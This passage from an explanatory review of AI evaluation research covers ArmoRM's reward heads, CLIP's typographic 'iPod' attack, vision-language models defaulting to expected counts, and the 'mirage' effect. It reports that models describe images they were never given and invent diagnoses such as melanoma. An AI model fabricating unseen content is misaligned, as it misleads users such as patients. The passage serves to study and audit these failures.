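On the Anthropic pairs, only one of the 19 heads reached the author's threshold of 65%. The others may still measure the attributes they are named for. Someone choosing the less harmful response may prefer a short refusal to detailed instructions, and an accurate verbosity head would then score the preferred response lower. The targeted pairs are a better test of whether the heads match their names, and the verbosity head did very well on them. The result for complexity is less certain because it comes from only 35 pairs.

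The evidence for the helpfulness head was weaker. On the 200 pairs that targeted helpfulness, the heads the author calls "safety", "harmlessness" and "instruction following" were right 71% of the time, and the helpfulness head 67%. The difference is only eight pairs, too few to show that the other heads are better, but the result gives no evidence that the helpfulness head measures helpfulness more specifically than they do.

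Scores for helpfulness and correctness were also almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.943. The author attributes such overlaps to the underlying network, because the heads' weights point in nearly independent directions. That is plausible, but correct responses also tend to be more helpful, so two accurate heads should often give similar scores.

Another test adds little evidence. The author trained probes to predict from the activations whether a head's score was above its median, and all 19 were correct at least 73.8% of the time. But each score is already a weighted sum of those activations, so a head with random weights would probably pass too.

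The audit also names heads for "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which appears in the developers' list, so it is unclear which outputs some of the results describe. It counts 18 of 19 heads as valid on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs, although four of the five figures in the table's column for those pairs are below its own threshold. HelpSteer2 is the successor to HelpSteer, which supplied the training ratings for the five heads in the table, so the test is less independent than the author suggests.

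The author points out that the developers validated only the combined score. The results that Wang and colleagues report on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, are for that score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it was built on. The combined score can be accurate even if individual heads are not, because the weights can compensate for their errors. The audit is therefore a reason not to assume that the heads measure the attributes they are named for, but it is not a reason to avoid using ArmoRM to rank responses.

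A stricter test would change one quality of a response and leave the rest alone. *RATE* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite responses in this way, to estimate how much a quality such as complexity affects the reward. The method is designed to allow for flaws in the rewrites. An auditor could apply it to each of ArmoRM's heads. The helpfulness score should change when a rewrite makes the response more helpful, but not when the rewrite only makes the response longer.

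## Pictures that contradict the expected answer

An auditor can test whether a model's report of black wings depends on the wings in the picture by showing it a crow with white wings. In such a conflict test, the picture shows something different from the expected answer. Researchers have run conflict tests with edited photographs, rare but real scenes, and words written on pieces of paper.

### How CLIP chooses among names

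CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them together on pictures with accompanying text, so that a picture and its own text get similar embeddings. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a list of category names, and CLIP compares the picture with each name. The probability of name k is

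P(k) = exp(s · cₖ) / Σ exp(s · cⱼ)

where cₖ is the cosine similarity between the picture and name k, the sum runs over every name j on the list, and s is a multiplier learned in training. This formula, called the softmax, turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose s is 100 and the list has three names. The table gives invented similarities for a photograph of an apple, before and after someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on it.

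| Name | Similarity, plain apple | Probability | Similarity, with note | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 0.26 | 93.6% | 0.25 | 1.8% |
| iPod | 0.23 | 4.7% | 0.29 | 98.2% |
| pizza | 0.22 | 1.7% | 0.21 | 0.0% |

The wording of the names affects the result. If the list says "fruit" instead of "apple", and "fruit" has a similarity of 0.24 to the plain apple, the probability of "fruit" is only 66.5%, although the picture is the same. The other names on the list also matter. Without "iPod", the apple with the note would be classified as "apple" with a probability of 98.2%, and an auditor would not notice the note's effect.

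### Written words

In 2021, Goh and colleagues put a paper note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the general finding that a handwritten label makes CLIP classify an object as the thing named on the label.

This test measures stability, because the object stays the same while something else changes. The answer "iPod" has some basis in the picture, since the word is there. Captions often repeat words visible in a picture, such as the name on a soup can, so training rewards CLIP for reading them. *Dyslexify* (2025) likewise attributes the vulnerability to CLIP's reliance on text in training. But someone who wants to know what the object is gets an answer that depends on the writing.

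According to *Not What You Asked For*, a benchmark called SCAM tested 99 vision-language models on photographs with misleading words and found an average accuracy drop of 26%. Other researchers traced the effect in CLIP to certain attention heads, which are components that pass information between parts of a picture. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without using labelled examples and suppressed them. Across five versions of CLIP, this improved the classification of objects with misleading words by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on general tests by at most 1%. Because the researchers changed only these heads, the result is evidence that the heads help cause the errors.

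Many larger vision-language models use CLIP to process pictures. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the CLIP component of several such models improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text. Adding a language model therefore does not remove the problem.

### Five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes

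A stricter test alters the detail that the model is asked about. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to count things in pictures where the familiar number was wrong. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from early 2025.

The researchers had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals, then used an image generator to draw each one from the side and add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals, of which 23 were birds with three legs and 68 were mammals with five. They also used image generators to alter the logos of car and shoe brands, for example by giving Adidas a fourth stripe. They used code for the other subjects, for example to add or remove a star or stripe on a flag, remove or replace a piece on a chessboard, or add or remove a row or column on a game board. Each picture came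 in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

Checking pictures by hand is essential because image generators also tend to produce what is familiar. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi logo with five circles, one generator often drew the usual four. In a later project, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 110 of 302 candidate pictures for counting (36.4%) passed inspection, compared with 88.9% for colour. Without this check, an auditor might mark "four" as wrong for a picture of a dog that does have four legs.

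The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" As a control, the researchers asked 132 questions about 66 unaltered images, and all five models answered every one correctly. This confirms that the models recognise the subjects and know the usual numbers. It doesn't show that they can count, because the usual number was always the right answer.

On the altered pictures, the models mostly gave the usual number.

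| Subject | Correct | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The table's figures for optical illusions include both unaltered images and altered ones that reverse the right answer. For instance, an altered image may show two circles that actually differ in size, while the circles in the familiar illusion are equal. Accuracy on the altered images alone was 23.7%, and using that figure would lower the overall average to about 13%.

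The 75.70% is a share of all answers. Since 82.95% of answers were wrong, the expected answer accounts for about 91% of the errors. The illusions inflate this slightly, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, but the share is still about 90% without them. If the models had just been bad at counting, their wrong answers would probably have varied more, to include six legs or three, for example.

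The expectation need not come from training. The researchers invented grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. More than half of the models' wrong answers for that cell were the number that would have fit the pattern.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on unaltered pictures and 25.11% on altered ones. The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the right answer was always "yes" for unaltered pictures and "no" for altered ones. A model that always said "yes" would score 100% on the unaltered pictures and 0% on the altered ones. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) leaves out yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes".

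### What changed the answers

The models' average accuracy was 17.05%. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered it to 12.56%. Without the name, telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy to 18.92%, and asking them to double-check raised it to 19.75%. Repeating the questions didn't help much either. Across five runs, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave their most common answer 92.79% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 91.25%.

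Removing the background had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. For the animals, "removing the background" meant cropping the picture to the part with the legs, which also makes the animal harder to recognise. The legs fill more of a cropped picture too, but size probably explains little of the gain, because accuracy was only about three points higher on the largest versions of the uncropped pictures than on the smallest.

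These figures also suggest that expectation is not the only problem. Expected answers fell by about 41 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 21, so other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%. Something similar happened when o4-mini received two labelled examples of animals and a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. Its expected answers fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but only 8.30% of its answers were correct. It mostly stopped answering "four" for a five-legged dog, but it still usually miscounted the legs. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%.

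### Is the extra leg missing from the model's activations?

A model might give the wrong count because the part that processes the picture loses the extra leg, or because later parts fail to use it. To investigate this, Vo and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small model whose activations are public, to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals.

The probe was right 95.26% of the time when it used the output of the vision component, and still right 89.08% of the time when it used the last layer of the language model. The full model's answers were right only 49.71% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, because it almost always answered "four". The researchers conclude that the language model overrides what the vision component has detected.

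However, the probe may have distinguished five-legged animals from four-legged ones without detecting any legs. An image generator had added a leg to every five-legged animal, while the four-legged ones needed no such edit, so the probe could have relied on any traces the editing left. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* describes a suitable precaution, which is to have the generator redraw the unaltered pictures too, without changing the fact in question. Vo and colleagues' probe also did well on drawings of four or five rectangles (99.42%), which makes it more plausible that the component encodes small numbers. But the full model was right on only 65.52% of those drawings, even though no one has a fixed expectation about how many rectangles a drawing contains.

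### Too little weight on the parts to be counted

Alzahrani and colleagues examined how much weight models give to the relevant part of a picture. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and marked the altered parts. They tested 16 models with multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and the models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on the altered pictures. They were misled more often by missing parts, giving the usual number for 64% to 67% of those pictures, than by added parts, where they gave it for 22% to 36%.

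For two models, the researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives each region of the picture as it produces its answer. The counted parts received 35.2% more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and 19.6% more for Gemma-3-4B. This is only a correlation, since parts that are easier to see might both attract more attention and be easier to count.

The researchers therefore changed the attention directly. In selected heads, they doubled or tripled the weight of the counted parts relative to the rest of the picture, and in some versions they gave the rest no weight. They tried 12 settings and reported the best one for each model. Average accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 3.3 points across 14 models. That supports a causal role for attention, but a small one, since accuracy on normal and altered pictures differed by 42 points. Either most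 of the failure has another cause, or changing attention in this way is too crude to correct it.

Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. Both results suggest that recognising the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer, even when the question doesn't name it.

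### When the final answer overrides a correct perception

Other errors may arise at the last step. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, looked for cases in which a model answers questions about the picture correctly but then completes a sentence about it wrongly. In one of their examples, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to fill the gap in "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The researchers split the task into four stages:

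1. **Finding the evidence:** Is soccer being played?
2. **Connecting it to the right people:** Are the women playing soccer? Are the men playing volleyball?
3. **Rejecting the misleading alternative:** Are the women playing volleyball? Are the men playing soccer?
4. **Deciding:** The model fills the gap.

They also measured how strongly the text by itself favoured the wrong word:

prior strength = P(wrong word) / (P(wrong word) + P(right word))

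The model computes both probabilities from the sentence alone. If it assigns 0.60 to "volleyball" and 0.006 to "soccer", the prior strength is 0.99.

Even when a model answered every question in the first three stages correctly, it sometimes filled the gap with the wrong word. This happened more often when the prior strength was at least 0.99. LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B's accuracy at the last stage was 89.9% with such strong priors and 97.7% otherwise. For the other four models, the difference was between 1.8 and 3.9 percentage points.

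To test whether the prior made the difference, Fang and colleagues reworded sentences while keeping their meaning. In a sentence about a woman holding a mushroom up to a girl, for example, they replaced "holding up to" with "holding in front of". Such changes could weaken the prior and alter the model's final word, even though its answers to the earlier questions stayed the same. They kept only rewordings that met their conditions, so they present these cases as evidence that the effect occurs, not as an estimate of how common it is. They add that rewording also changes the text in other ways, so the prior may not be the only cause.

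Their own figures suggest that most errors arise earlier. When a model kept the wrong word it had chosen without the picture, it usually passed the first two stages but rejected the alternative only 16% to 30% of the time. So at most a minority of these errors followed a fully correct perception. This measure is uncertain, because the right answer is "yes" in the first two stages and "no" in the third, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would show the same pattern.

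*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that training on text can change what a model reports about a picture. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on sentences about rare but real exceptions to its strongest expectations. Its accuracy on pictures that conflicted with its expectations rose from 51.29% to 59.01%.

### Are altered pictures a fair test?

A five-legged dog is so unlikely that "four" might be a sensible answer if the picture were unclear. Fang and colleagues also question whether conclusions from such pictures apply to ordinary ones, since models may never have learned to process such unusual images.

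Ma and colleagues addressed this by using scenes that can really occur. Their test has 4,500 items, using web photographs where possible and generated pictures otherwise. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that equals 114. When asked what he wrote, most leading models answered 114. Because the expected answer may differ between models, the researchers recorded each model's answer without the picture, then counted how often it gave the same answer when the picture contradicted it.

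| Model | Kept the expected answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 72.1% | 21.5% |

The failure therefore extends beyond impossible animals, although the strongest models in this test used the picture more often than not. Ma and colleagues write that larger models do not reliably do better, but their overall figures mostly show improvement with size. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share of expected answers fell from 63.2% in the smallest version to 37.0% in the largest. But Vo and colleagues had found that the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models gave the expected answer more often on their pictures.

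People also overlook such changes if they have too little time. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people pictures of animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. People counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time at 0.2 seconds and 93.75% of the time at 2 seconds. The five models averaged 2.1% on the same set. The comparison slightly favours people, because half of the ten pictures each person saw were altered, and anyone who noticed one extra leg would look for others, while the models had no such warning. But when Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some pictures had been altered and that they should count only what they saw, average accuracy rose only to 53.8%.

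In that test, the majority vote of 25 people was correct on 97.5% of the altered pictures. A single person would probably do somewhat worse, because a majority vote removes most individual slips. Still, both studies make it unlikely that the pictures were too ambiguous to answer.

### Newer models

Later models have improved on some subjects but not others. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72% overall. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.72% of the time but animals' legs 4.76%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a different set of pictures. In counting, its accuracy was 93.2% on original pictures and 15.1% on altered ones, where it gave the expected answer 84.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar drop in counting, from 84.1% to 19.5%. On altered pictures from industry, however, GPT-5 was right 85.1% of the time, more often than on the originals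 (72.6%).

Alzahrani and colleagues included two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, in their tests. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of any model on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Both commercial models did worse on altered pictures than Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download and which scored 64.6%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

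The researchers had switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before answering. Switching it on for four downloadable models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. In Ma and colleagues' test, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step had the opposite effect, raising its share of expected answers from 42.7% to 47.7%.

Making a model locate each item may help more. Vo and colleagues tested Molmo-72B, which was trained to point at objects in a picture. When it pointed at the legs before giving a number, it counted them correctly on 90.1% of the altered animals. Telling the five main models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%. When o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures, it did so for only 29.66% of the questions. It was right on about half of those, though it may have used the tools on questions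 that suited them. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026 with both reasoning and image tools available, so users of those models may get more accurate answers than these scores suggest.

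## Reports about images that were never shown

In the conflict tests, the model always had a picture. Input removal is a simpler audit in which the auditor sends the question without the picture and checks the answer. If someone asks which type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray but forgets to attach the image, the model should say that it is missing.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that when leading models are asked about an image they were never shown, they usually describe one anyway. The researchers call this the mirage effect and distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to its account of something it did receive.

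### Two hundred questions without pictures

The researchers' test set, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, handwriting and licence plates. They sent each question, without an image or further instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models answered more than 60% of the questions as if they had seen an image.

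The answers could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit the tissue it named.

To calculate the mirage rate, Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 read each response and decide whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty:

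mirage rate = 100% − share of responses that do either

This rule can err in both directions. It may count a response as a mirage when the model writes only "please see a doctor about this", which describes nothing. It may also miss a response like "this might be a diffusion-weighted scan", which invents a scan, because of the word "might".

The rate also depends on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models were more likely to notice a missing image in the companies' chat products than through developer interfaces, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message largely removed this difference. That line is false, so it tests whether a model will contradict the user.

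Some prompts leave a model no room to say that an image is missing. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the basic prompt tells models to answer without explanation, and to give only the option letter if there are options. A judge then looks for any mention of a missing image. A model that follows the instructions can't mention one, so the mirage rate partly measures how well models follow instructions.

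Asadi and colleagues also examined which diagnoses a model invents. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each, telling it that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but diseases were more common overall. Heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers came up often. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis. The test doesn't show that the model also overdiagnoses disease in real images.

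### The mirage score

Removing images from a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, shows how many of the questions a model can answer without them. Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

They tested four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%, and average scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

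The score ignores the answers that a model would get right by chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with images and 56% without, on questions with five options. Its mirage score is 56/80, or 0.70. But random guessing would give 20%, so a fairer measure is

share of above-chance accuracy retained = (56 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.60

The difference is larger for yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that is right 75% of the time with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 0.67, although it retains none of its above-chance accuracy.

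The same correction can be applied to real results, using the number of questions that each model answered correctly without images. The table shows this correction for MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images, assuming five options per question.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Above-chance accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
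| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

These figures also conflict with one of the study's main claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA, images added 36.7 percentage points to an accuracy of 32.1%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions, they added 39.9 points to 37.9%. The claim may come from a different run of the experiment. On yes-or-no questions, the claim would hold for almost any model, because random guessing gets about 50% right and images can't add more than another 50 points.

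### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters that can't process images, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set of ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, and left out the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model did better than every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

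Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, cites this result in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* as a sign that "something is deeply wrong". The most obvious fault is in the benchmark. For instance, if its correct options tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones, a model can learn that pattern from 100,000 examples. The researchers chose a language model released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already memorised the test questions.

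The comparison with radiologists is less informative because they had the X-rays but had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The result also shows only that the cues the text-only model learned are present, not that other models use them. An auditor could look for these cues by training the same model on the answer options alone.

### When the model knows that it is guessing

To find questions that don't need a picture, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

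The researchers conclude that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the question. When it behaves as if there were a picture, it also uses patterns in the benchmark that people can't easily detect. But besides telling the model that the image was missing, the added instruction asked it to guess and give its reason, and either request might affect how carefully the model works. To separate these effects, an auditor could tell the model that the image is missing, ask it to describe the most likely image, and then have it answer from that description. If accuracy recovered, the improvement would probably come from the description itself.

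Whatever the cause, a designer who uses only the guessing prompt will miss some questions that models can answer without the picture.

### How B-Clean filters a benchmark

B-Clean is the researchers' proposed remedy. It removes these questions from an existing benchmark as follows:

1. Give every model in the comparison all the questions without images, and without mentioning that the images are missing.
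2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then also remove any questions that it answers correctly.
4. Test the original models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

Asadi and colleagues applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, omitting the third step. On MicroVQA, the filter left 240 of the 1,042 questions. Accuracy with images was lower on those 240 than on the full set, falling from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1, from 63.5% to 22.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 68.8% to 23.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

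Many of the 802 questions may have been good. If three models guess at random among five options, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the filter would remove about half of a benchmark whose questions contained no clues. More of the good questions would be kept if each question were asked several times and only those that a model answered correctly more often than chance would explain were removed.

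GPT-5.1's 15.4% is also below the 20% that guessing would give. It answered 37 of 240 questions correctly, where guessing would average 48. A random guesser would do that badly only about one time in 20, so luck is possible, but the filter is a likely explanation. Every remaining question is one that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If it favors the same answer with the image, and the image isn't clear enough to change that answer, it will be wrong again. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to a given question would score 0%.

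The cleaned questions thus resemble the five-legged dogs, because the expected answer is always wrong. They probably include an unusually large share of difficult questions and faulty reference labels, as ImageNet-Hard does. The 15.4% is therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-5.1 uses ordinary microscope images. The researchers warn against treating the results as absolute scores or comparing them with the results of models that took no part in the cleaning. Those models would have an advantage, because nobody removed the questions they can answer without images.

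Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapping places on both. The two models were only about one percentage point apart on one cleaned set (428 questions) and two points apart on the other (514 questions), so the new order could easily be due to chance.

### Answerable questions and ignored pictures

These experiments are good evidence that models can answer many benchmark questions without images, but they don't show whether models ignore the images they do receive. A doctor who reads that a heavy smoker is coughing up blood may suspect lung cancer before seeing the X-ray, and still examine it carefully.

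The models in the study seem to have used many of the images. The cleaned version of MMMU-Pro contains 428 questions that all three models got wrong without images. With images, they answered between 67.1% and 72.8% correctly. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the images must have made a large difference. On the cleaned MicroVQA questions, by contrast, all three models were close to chance. Asking the cleaned questions a second time without images would show how many correct answers come from variation between runs.

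Asadi and colleagues argue that a high benchmark score can't establish that a model used the images. They do not claim that models never use images, and The Decoder's report on the study repeats this caveat. They recommend reporting how much accuracy the images add.

The amount that images add to a model's accuracy varies widely. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compared accuracy with and without images in ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents and video frames. Images added 1.2 percentage points in one domain and 77.3 in another. A small gain would not prove that a model ignores images, since it might use an image that supports the answer it would have given anyway. To tell the difference, an auditor needs a conflict test, in which the image contradicts that answer.

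### Probes for models that have the picture

If a model gives the same answer with and without a picture, its activations might show whether it used the picture. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect this in two downloadable models, Ovis2.5 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 32 billion. They took questions from VQA-RAD, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA.

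The probes needed labelled examples, but nobody can see from a response whether it depended on the picture. The researchers therefore ran each question with and without the image and labelled the response to the version with the image by comparing the two:

- **Mirage-like:** both responses give the same answer and use similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts).
- **Non-mirage-like:** without the image, the model says that it can't answer or is uncertain because the image is missing.
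- **Ambiguous:** without the image, the model answers as if it had one, but its answer or wording differs from the response with the image. The researchers left these cases out.

This is a behavioural proxy for what they want to know, as they acknowledge. Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. Without the X-ray, it answers "no", because most X-rays don't show one. With the X-ray, it examines the lungs and correctly answers "no" in much the same words. This second answer gets the label "mirage-like", although it depended on the image.

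To prevent the probes from relying on the topic or wording of a question, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. If the five versions produced both kinds of response, they took one of each. The resulting pair has the same image and nearly the same question, but different labels. They trained four types of probe on these pairs:

- A linear probe receives the activations from one layer.
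- A small neural network receives the same activations, and could find patterns that a linear probe would miss.
- A second linear probe receives the activations from all layers at once.
- The difference probe, also linear, receives the activations from the run with the image minus those from the run without it.

The baseline was a simple text classifier trained on the words of the responses. The table shows accuracy for probes of the residual stream, the main set of activations that each layer passes to the next. Chance accuracy is 50%.

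| Classifier | Ovis, VQA-RAD | Ovis, all three | Qwen, VQA-RAD | Qwen, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Small neural network | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| All layers | 67.0% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Difference probe | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Words of the response | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |

Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the difference probe recovers the mirage signal most cleanly. But its accuracy isn't comparable with the other probes' accuracy, because it uses both runs, and the researchers calculated the labels from the same runs. The two responses are nearly identical in a mirage-like case, whereas in a non-mirage-like case the response without the image is a statement that the image is missing. If the activations come from the text of each response, as they did for many of these probes, subtracting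 them should make the two cases easy to tell apart. A text classifier that received both responses could probably do equally well, since the labelling rule uses only those responses.

A control task with random labels would not reveal this problem, because the problem doesn't depend on how much a probe can memorise. It would be better to feed the model the same response with and without the image, then subtract the activations.

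The ordinary linear probes are better evidence, because they receive only the run with the image. Their advantage over the text classifier is moderate, between about 7 and 13 percentage points in the table. Ben-Levi and colleagues write that the linear probes trained on pairs did better than the text classifier for every model, benchmark and part of the network, but their results include an exception for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where a linear probe of one type of component scored 63.3% and the text classifier 66.7%. Neither figure is very reliable, because that dataset had only 18 paired examples. When the researchers trained on all labelled responses instead of pairs, the text classifier did better than the residual-stream linear probe in every comparison. They say that probes trained this way probably pick up textual cues.

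The reported accuracies for attention heads reach 81% with Qwen, but each figure is the best test result among all the heads and layers. With so many candidates, some will do well by luck. Choosing the head on one set of examples and testing it on another would avoid this.

### Text priors or false visual content?

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from what it has learned about text, without using visual information. In the second, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. The distinction would matter to benchmark designers, because removing clues from the questions should reduce the first kind but might not affect the second.

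They base this mainly on differences between benchmarks. Probes did best on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. GPT-5-mini judged that people would need the image for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirage-like responses, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. However, it gave the same verdict for 99% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to non-mirage-like responses, so the high figure applies to VQA-RAD questions in general, not specifically to those that led to mirages.

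A second measure, the Prior Harnessing Index (PHI), shows how much the question helps a model find the correct answer without an image:

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If the logarithms are natural, an index of 1.20 means that the question makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. Some of this increase may come from the format. A model is unlikely to reply with a letter after "What is the answer?", but a list of options makes every letter more probable, including the correct one. Using a list of options alone as the baseline would remove this effect.

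None of this shows that a model forms a false picture. The researchers also probed the vision component and the layers that connect it to the language model, and found no mirage signal there. That result is hard to interpret because the two examples in a pair share an image, so a component that processes only the image would produce the same activations for both.

Ben-Levi and colleagues call the two kinds a hypothesis and leave causal tests to future work. One such test would be to alter the model's activations along the direction a probe has found and check whether its answers then change more when the picture changes. This would also reduce the reliance on the stand-in labels, because an auditor could observe the outcome in the model's behaviour.

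### Training models to notice

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train vision-language models. They prove that, under the usual loss, the best model that ignores images is worse than the best model that uses them by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is the mutual information from the medical audits, here measuring how much the image V reveals about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "no" for 90% of X-rays, and that the X-ray always settles the question. Using the X-ray then reduces the loss by 0.47 bits on average. If half of the X-rays showed a fracture, the reduction would be 1 bit. Predictable answers therefore weaken the training pressure to use the image but don't remove it.

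Training examples also normally come with the right image, so the loss never penalises a model for answering without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. This could explain the skew towards disease, since people tend to collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy. The explanation rests on an assumption about what models do, which Ahmed and colleagues did not test by examining activations.

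As a remedy, they pair each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and train the model to decline to answer in the last three cases. Before this stage, they train the connection between the vision and language components to distinguish correct images from wrong ones.

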